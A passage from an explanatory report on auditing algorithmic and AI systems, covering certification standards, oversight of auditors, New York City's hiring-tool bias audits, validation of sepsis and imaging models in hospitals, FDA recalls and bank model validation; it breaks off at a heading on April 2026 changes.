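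The laws may matter more once other rules require audits. Illinois, for example, will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that California's framework was a first step towards a system where more audits are required or expected.

### Certificates for companies and their certifiers

Companies can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The standard requires organisations to assess risks, carry out internal audits and correct problems. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. National accreditation bodies can use it to check that a certifier is competent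 and impartial.

A certificate does not show that a particular model is accurate or fair. The company decides which parts of its business the management system covers, so buyers should check that the certificate includes the product they are buying. The company also normally chooses and pays the certifier, and accreditation has to counteract the resulting conflict of interest.

### Overseeing the auditors

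Kalkar and colleagues propose a permanent body to approve AI auditors and inspect their work, modelled partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002, decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The AI body could be a government agency or a private non-profit, but it would not carry out audits itself. It would approve each auditor for particular kinds of work, so a firm approved to assess AI tutors in schools would need separate approval to assess cyberattack capabilities.

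The overseer would inspect a mix of randomly chosen audits, high-stakes audits and audits that had drawn credible complaints. If an auditor's conclusions lacked support, the auditor would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An auditor with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments and could lose its approval.

These inspections would give AI auditors a reason to work carefully even when the client would prefer that they didn't. But an inspector who reads only the auditor's files sees the same evidence the auditor saw. To catch a lender that had deleted rejected applications before the audit, the inspector would have to look beyond those files, much as Gujarat's back-checkers did when they returned to the plants.

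### The shortage of auditors and standards

Many of these proposals assume that enough qualified auditors exist and know what to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a legislative hearing, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber's representative said that AI auditing lacked objective standards and ways to judge auditors' quality, and that a register without them would create distrust.

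Kalkar and colleagues support creating IVOs but largely agree about the shortage. They report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers and the evaluators those companies already hire. People in the two groups often know one another and think alike about AI's risks, and rules on shareholdings don't change that. There are also no agreed criteria or institutions yet for certifying individual AI evaluators.

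The objection is weaker for some audits than for others. An auditor can calculate a selection-rate ratio with established methods, but nobody has a comparably settled way to test whether a model would deceive its developer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest introducing requirements as methods become reliable, and making auditors say when no validated method exists. They also suggest testing evaluators' skills, sometimes by including a practice case in their ordinary work without telling them.

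Auditors would still need to be independent even if standards improved. Gujarat's auditors had relevant degrees, official certification and a standard way to measure pollution, but they still filed false reports. However, the shortage of qualified firms limits how much a levy or a random draw can help with audits of the most advanced models, because the administrator may have only a few firms to choose from, most of which may already have worked for the developer.

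## Hiring: a narrow audit required by law

Standards for AI audits are scarce, but New York City's Local Law 144 specifies exactly what auditors must calculate. Employers that use certain hiring software must obtain a yearly "bias audit" and publish a summary of it. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

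### Which tools need an audit

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the law's terms. An employer needs an audit if all of the following are true:

1. The tool makes predictions about candidates or sorts them into groups, and a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights.
2. The tool produces a simplified output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Software that only transcribes interviews doesn't count.
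3. The employer uses that output to screen people for a job or promotion, and either considers nothing else, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

The last condition depends on the employer more than on the software. Suppose two companies buy the same CV-scoring tool. One weights the score at 50 per cent, the interview at 30 and references at 20, so it needs an audit. The other weights the score at 40 per cent and the interview at 45, so it doesn't need one. Applicants can't see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

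*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that software vendors lobbied for narrower definitions while the city was writing the rules. Civil society groups wanted to drop the condition about how heavily the employer relies on the tool, but the city kept it.

### Who may audit, and with what data

The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. Auditors do not need a licence, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay them. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had done early audits in-house, on the grounds that another department was independent. The ban on auditors who work for the employer appears to rule that out.

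Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of the tool assessing real candidates. These can come from one employer or several that use the same tool. An employer may rely on pooled records only if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. But the rule sets no minimum contribution, so an employer that supplied 50 of 100,000 records could post an audit that reveals almost nothing about its own hiring.

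If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The published summary must then explain why and describe how the test data was generated or obtained. The rule does not define "statistically significant".

The auditor may also leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if the summary discloses the omission. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law leaves auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

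### The ratios, and the missing pass mark

If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection-rate ratio. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. Both results are impact ratios under the law. The auditor calculates them by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which comes to 23 ratios in the department's sample audits.

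A published table for a CV-screening tool might look like this:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 92 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 180 | 72 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Black | 120 | 36 | 30% | 0.60 |

*The tool also assessed 50 people of unknown race or ethnicity.*

The employer must post these figures on the jobs section of its website, along with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date it started using the tool. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

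After these steps, the employer can keep using the tool despite its ratio of 0.60, because the law sets no pass mark and doesn't require anyone to fix a biased tool. Other discrimination laws still apply. One of the department's sample audits, for a tool that scores "culture fit", shows a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

In that sample, two groups share the top rate of 75 per cent, and one of them has only four members. A rate from such a small group may be high by luck, which makes every other group's ratio look worse. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the test loses statistical validity because nobody chooses the groups to compare before looking at the data. Auditors may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but four people can exceed that share in a small audit.

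Comparing scores with the median can also hide bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. The required figures would not show this difference.

The law also doesn't require the audit to check whether the tool picks good workers. A tool that selected people at random would be useless, but with enough applicants its ratios would be close to 1.00. The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability, religion or pregnancy, although employers have long discriminated on these grounds too.

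### Why silence doesn't prove a breach

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

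The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It might be unaware of the law, or still looking for an auditor. It might have posted the documents where the students couldn't find them, or sent notices only to people who applied, which the students did not do. Or it might have had an audit and kept the results private. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many should, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

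The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of jobs. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. An employer could reasonably decide that breaking the law is the cheaper risk. Publishing a poor ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation.

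### What the published audits contain

Outsiders can compare the auditors' results because all the auditors use the same formula. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) combines 116 audits by 11 auditors into one dataset covering July 2023 to early November 2024. Compiling it took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection of audits.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. In their smaller collection, Wright and colleagues had found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. The two results are closer than they look, because the 53 per cent figure counts whole audits, and an audit with more than 20 ratios is included even if only one of them is low.

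Under this formula, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because the auditor divides by the highest rate. Yet 54 per cent of the audits reported a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits unknown applicants far outnumbered known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each group's ratio as if every unknown applicant belonged to that group. In the table above, if all 50 unknown applicants were Black and the tool rejected all of them, the Black selection rate would be 36 out of 170 and the ratio 0.42. If the tool selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.01.

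With this method, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70 per cent of the published ratios. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is deliberately extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Some audits revealed very little about the tool. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and in one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Several companies that used software from the vendor HireVue posted reports with many identical results, probably because the auditor pooled their data. Readers of a pooled audit often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

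One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Data the auditors could not get

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits or knew the field well. The calculation was easy, but the data was hard to obtain. The vendor often holds the records, but the law places duties only on the employer, so the auditor and the employer have to persuade the vendor to cooperate. Some vendors were reluctant to release sensitive data, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access.

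Some employers had never collected applicants' race or sex and wrongly believed that this made bias impossible. One had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Other audits used names to guess people's race or sex, which the city does not allow. An auditor pointed out that a dishonest firm could easily pick the records that gave "stellar results", since the city offers almost no guidance on sampling.

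Some interviewees credited the audits with leading clients to document their systems and discuss how they used them. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly. Auditors also used the audits to sell further services, and they disagreed about whether an independent auditor should advise the client at all.

### Enforcement since the Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff tested the city's complaints line, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the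 department.

The two reviews reached such different results partly because the city had not followed its own written procedure or consulted its technology office. Both reviews covered only companies known to have published an audit, so neither could detect an employer that had failed to publish a required one.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints to the right staff, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look systematically for violations that nobody had complained about, research why it received so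 few complaints, or fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale in November, says the department has gained staff and funding under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. That makes stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but employers that stay silent will remain hard to catch as long as the department waits for complaints.

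### Access by agreement: the pymetrics audit

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by Christo Wilson and colleagues, describes an audit with much deeper access. Researchers at Northeastern University examined software from pymetrics, a company that used online games to assess job candidates. The company said it tested its models against the four-fifths rule before employers used them. It gave the researchers its source code, so they could check whether the software ran the test and whether someone could get around it. They concluded that the safeguard worked as described. An auditor with only a table of selection rates could not have told whether a good ratio came from a reliable safeguard or from luck.

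Critics objected to the audit's scope and funding. The auditors saw far more than Local Law 144 requires, but they did not examine whether doing well at the games predicted doing well at the job. A tool that met the four-fifths rule could therefore pass even if it chose poor workers. Pymetrics also paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. This doesn't make the findings about the code wrong, but the company helped decide what the audit would cover.

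### Access by court order: Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to provide evidence that it would not volunteer. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge later ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features. New York's applicants and researchers have no comparable way to find out which employers use a tool.

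The case was still unresolved in October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described it as a test of whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims. If it reaches trial, the plaintiffs' experts may be able to examine internal documents and data that no bias audit requires, including evidence about age, which Local Law 144 does not cover. But those experts work for one side, and courts often keep commercial secrets confidential. If the parties settle before trial, the public may never learn what the experts found.

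## Health care: does the system work for these patients, here

Accuracy comes first in health care because a wrong prediction can injure or kill a patient, whereas New York's hiring audits do not have to check whether a tool picks good workers. A model that works in one hospital may fail in another, so researchers use external validation, which means testing the model on data from a place or period not used to build it. Many studies skip this step. *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities*, a review of software that looks for weak bones in medical images, found external validation in only 20 of the studies it covered, or 36 per cent.

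To test software that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, an auditor has to link each patient's risk scores to that patient's later records and compare the scores with a confirmed diagnosis. The auditor also needs workflow data, such as when the alert appeared and what the doctors had already ordered, because a correct alert adds little if the patient is already on antibiotics.

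Confirmed diagnoses are often missing. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* compared three commercial tools on the same scans and found that they did not consistently detect the same nodules. The researchers could not determine which tool was right, partly because doctors seldom have reason to biopsy a small nodule found by chance.

### The first Epic sepsis model

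Epic Systems sells software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the model, published an external validation in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. During each stay, the model recalculated the patient's score every 15 minutes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

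The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. When the researchers set the alert threshold at a score of 6, they found that:

- The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total.
- It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent.
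- Only 12 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case.
- It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap in AUROC to the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. But a model can score well on Epic's definition by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, and those patients least need an alert.

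The researchers could test this because they had the times of the doctors' orders as well as the scores and diagnoses. They had these records because their hospital was Epic's customer, which makes the study a second-party examination. A third party would have needed the hospital's cooperation to repeat it.

Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports validation figures for the first model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

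### The second Epic model at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a different kind of model, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

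| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new model beat the old one at every site, and the results were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured. But the right alert threshold varied greatly between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The model also did worse at the two specialist referral hospitals, where patients stayed longer and more developed sepsis after admission.

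The last row of the table matters because Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. Counting those cases as misses lowers the share of sepsis cases caught at Michigan from 60 to about 42 per cent, though an alert could have given doctors little warning in these cases.

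The study's definition of sepsis also depended on what doctors did, because it required both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert could therefore look correct because it had prompted a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests this effect was small. All four sites had fine-tuned the model, so the results may not apply to a hospital that installs it unchanged. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

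Patient mix would affect the value of an alert even if the model worked equally well everywhere. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of patients without it. In a hospital where 7 per cent of patients have sepsis, 31 per cent of its alerts are correct. Where 2 per cent have it, only 11 per cent are correct, and staff may start to ignore the alerts.

### Different scanners, different results

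Equipment can affect a model's performance as much as patients do. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI product on 22,673 breast X-rays from a Swiss screening programme. The product gives each X-ray a score for suspected cancer. At a threshold of 23 on every machine, it flagged 90.5 per cent of cancers on Siemens and GE machines but 65.7 per cent on Philips machines.

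The maker said it had trained the product mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 raised the share of cancers flagged to 77.1 per cent, still well below the other two. The Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers, so they are imprecise. The researchers also simulated the product working alone, but its maker intends it to assist radiologists.

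The researchers matched the screening data to the regional cancer registry and found 15 cancers that doctors had diagnosed within a year of an X-ray that had looked clear. Without the registry, the researchers would have counted those X-rays as healthy, including the ten that the AI product had flagged.

A different product had the opposite problem with Siemens machines. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found that, in British breast screening, readings with AI detected cancer better than human readings did on Hologic images but worse on Siemens images. Siemens images made up only 0.9 per cent of the product's training images. The paper also cites an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade that changed an AI tool's performance. A hospital therefore needs to repeat its checks when it changes equipment or software, even if the AI model has not changed.

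### Scans the software never received

An accurate model can't help a patient whose scan never reaches it. O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, studied the use of software to look for blood clots in the lungs on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. At a Dublin hospital in late 2023, the software did not analyse 1,179 of 5,523 eligible scans, or 21.3 per cent. About half of the unanalysed scans were heart and neck scans affected by a local routing fault, which the hospital corrected near the end of the study after contacting the vendor.

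The software detected 21 of the 32 known clots on the scans it analysed, or 66 per cent. The rate falls to 60 per cent if the three clots on scans it never received are included. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers relied on the radiologists' original reports to identify clots and so could not count any that both the radiologist and the software missed.

The hospital nevertheless reported clots on 0.63 per cent of these scans after it introduced the software, up from 0.35 per cent a year earlier. Some of the increase may have come from radiologists searching more carefully. Many of the extra clots were in smaller arteries, and doctors don't know whether treating the extra clots helps patients much.

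Audits of the model alone cannot find a routing fault. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent targeted the full system. In their own review, health care accounted for 34.5 per cent of the system-level audit papers, more than any other field.

### The health-cost algorithm

A study of racial bias shows which records an auditor needs to have together. Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs and use an algorithm to help choose them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. Patients scoring in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, while those between the 55th and 96th percentiles might qualify if their doctor agreed.

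The conclusion changes with the data available:

| Records the auditor holds | What they show |
|---|---|
| Scores and race | Black patients were 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, though only about 12% of the sample |
| Scores, race and later costs | Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs |
| Scores, race, costs and health | Black patients with the same score were considerably sicker |

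An audit like New York's, which compares selection rates, would have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Comparing its predictions with the actual outcome would have shown that it was accurate for both groups. The researchers found the bias only when they added measures of illness. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

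The algorithm used predicted costs as a substitute for medical need. Black patients received less care than equally sick White patients, so their care cost less and they got lower scores. The researchers calculated that without this bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5 per cent of those who qualified automatically. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both costs and chronic conditions. This version reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

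The researchers needed to know that the model predicted costs, but they did not need its weights. They had to decide how to measure illness. A count of diagnoses can understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, so the researchers also looked for signs of uncontrolled illness.

### Review before sale

Regulators, outside laboratories, accreditors and hospitals can all examine a clinical AI system, but they have different evidence.

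| Examiner | Evidence it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or notified body, before sale | The maker's test results, technical documents and quality procedures | Results from each hospital that will use the system |
| Outside laboratory | The system's results on records from other hospitals | This hospital's patients, equipment and routines |
| Accreditor | The hospital's policies, monitoring and staff training | A test of each product's accuracy |
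| Hospital | Its own patients' scores, diagnoses and treatment | The training data and the model's internal workings |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k). The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but does not have to run a prospective trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that a device cleared on weak evidence can then be the basis for clearing the next one. New kinds of device can take the De Novo route, which requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Some software that advises clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review it.

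In the European Union, a notified body must assess most diagnostic software, and the AI Act will add requirements from August 2028. The product in the Swiss mammography study carried the CE mark, which shows that a device meets EU law, but the clinics couldn't determine from the mark what threshold to use on their Philips machines.

### Recalls of devices without clinical validation

Recalls offer some evidence on whether lighter testing lets faulty devices through. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some of them several times. Of the 182 recalls, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

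The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after Lee and colleagues adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. But they relied on the FDA's public summaries, so some makers may have tested their devices without reporting it.

A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link among 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of those without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. After accounting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a 4.9 per cent risk of recall within a year without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily.

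Hardware may be part of the explanation, since makers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1 per cent of standalone software. The two studies also drew on largely the same FDA list, so neither independently confirms the other. Recalls are a poor measure of accuracy, because somebody has to notice a fault first. A hospital that never checks its sepsis alerts against diagnoses may not notice that the model misses two-thirds of cases.

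### Assurance laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and others, has promoted a national network of assurance laboratories. Its leaders set out the plan around the start of 2024. The laboratories would test companies' models on patient records and report the results in a common format. Hospitals without the staff to run such tests could use the results to choose products.

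Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected that the plan would give large companies and medical centres influence over the testing of their competitors. A medical centre that sells its own sepsis model, for example, has a financial interest in how Epic's model is judged. Start-ups could also find testing fees harder to pay than established companies would.

Even a completely independent laboratory could not have told Michigan to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory to set its at 37, because the right threshold depended on each hospital's patients and routines. Each hospital would therefore still need to test the product locally. A laboratory could rule out a model that performs badly everywhere, or test one on images from every common make of scanner. It might do so without showing patients' data to the vendor, using the secure hardware or cryptographic methods used for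 other hidden records.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance that puts much of this work on the hospital. It recommends that, before buying a tool, hospitals ask the vendor how it tested the tool and looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. Hospitals should then keep testing the tool, most often where it influences clinical decisions, and agree with the vendor on who will monitor it. The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety incidents confidentially to an independent body so that others can learn from them.

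Many hospitals would struggle to follow this advice. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) cites research showing that 61 per cent of hospitals that used AI had checked its accuracy locally and only 44 per cent had used their own data to check for bias. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small hospital is more likely to trust the vendor's assurances. Small hospitals also see fewer cases, which makes their own checks less precise. A hospital with 40 sepsis cases a year could estimate the share its model detects only to within about 15 percentage points.

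In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for health care organisations that covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, transparency and training. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced in July that the New Jersey network was the first to earn it. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* states that the programme does not certify individual products. A certified hospital should have a procedure for catching a bad sepsis model, but the certificate does not show that its current model is good.

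### What vendors must tell hospitals

US hospitals are about to lose a source of information on the tools they buy. Since January 2025, a developer that offers a predictive tool in federally certified health record software has had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include the tool's intended use, known risks, funding and training data, and how the developer validated it.

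A new federal rule, HTI-5, removes the requirement for model cards. ONC, the US health IT office, published the rule as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) on 28 October. It takes effect on 27 December, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria for certified software, but it "significantly scaled back" that plan, Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, and the final rule removes 14.

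The office argued when it proposed the change that model cards had not shown clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a law firm's summary. The first Epic model partly supports this argument, because its information sheet gave an AUROC far above what Michigan measured. However, a careful buyer would have seen why to be sceptical if the sheet had also explained how Epic defined sepsis. Hospitals can still ask vendors for such details, as the Joint Commission recommends, but a small hospital has less power to insist on an answer.

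### Note-writers and patient chatbots

A sepsis model's warning turns out to be right or wrong, but software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note has no single correct output, because two doctors could write different notes that are both good. The auditor therefore needs a list of faults to look for, such as an invented symptom, a missing allergy or a wrong dose, and a rule for deciding which are serious.

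To find omissions, the auditor needs a recording or transcript of the consultation. The auditor also needs both the software's draft of the note and the version the doctor signed. The draft shows how often the software makes mistakes, and the signed version shows how many of them the doctor misses.

Clinicians have to judge the notes, and they may disagree. Suppose two doctors review the same notes, each marks 10 per cent as seriously faulty, and they agree on 90 per cent of the notes. That sounds reassuring, but each doctor has confirmed only half of the faults that the other found. Researchers often correct for agreement by luck with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

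kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would produce agreement on 82 per cent of these notes, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement. For comparison, two researchers in Ren and colleagues' study reached 0.80 when they classified safety notices about medical devices.

Serious faults may also be too rare for a small audit to find. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A hospital that produces 100,000 notes a year could have about 1,000 with a serious fault. The Joint Commission's guidance suggests that hospitals can check documentation tools less often than tools that drive clinical decisions. That seems too lax for a tool that writes notes, because the next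 doctor may rely on a note's allergy information when prescribing a drug.

Patient chatbots are harder to audit because the right answer can depend on something the patient has not mentioned. If someone asks how to treat a headache, a safe chatbot may need to ask whether it came on suddenly. An auditor can test this with scripted patients who reveal the warning sign only when asked, and have clinicians judge whether the chatbot sent the right ones to hospital. But real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than scripted ones, so the auditor also needs a sample of real conversations, linked where possible to what happened to the patients afterward. Often they can't be linked, because a patient who follows bad advice may go to a different hospital or not seek care at all.

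## Finance and insurance: model risk and unequal treatment

Large banks employ teams to test models independently before anyone relies on them, which many hospitals cannot do. Banks use models to approve loans, set interest rates, look for money laundering and estimate future losses, so a bad model can cost them a lot of money. US regulators call the risk of such losses to the bank "model risk". A separate body of law protects customers whom a model treats unfairly.

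### How banks validate models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises national banks, published guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. They and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the main parts of the older method: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring.

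To judge conceptual soundness, validators ask whether a model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. For a credit model, they might ask why the developers chose certain variables and whether the loans in the training data resemble those the bank makes now. If a model is too complicated to assess from theory, they can use tools that estimate each variable's influence, or compare the model's results with those of another model.

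Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened, as the lender's auditor did with default rates. If the error exceeds a limit the bank has set, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model. Monitoring continues these checks while the model is in use, because customers, products and the economy change.

Validators have to provide what the regulators call effective challenge. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank that managers act on their findings.

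Most validators are employees of the bank, and so are the internal auditors who check whether validation works. As a further check, government examiners can demand the model's documents and the validators' reports, but they keep their own findings confidential.

Validation can also miss unfairness. A model that rejects creditworthy applicants from a small ethnic group may cost the bank very little, so it could pass every test of model risk.

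### What changed in April 2026

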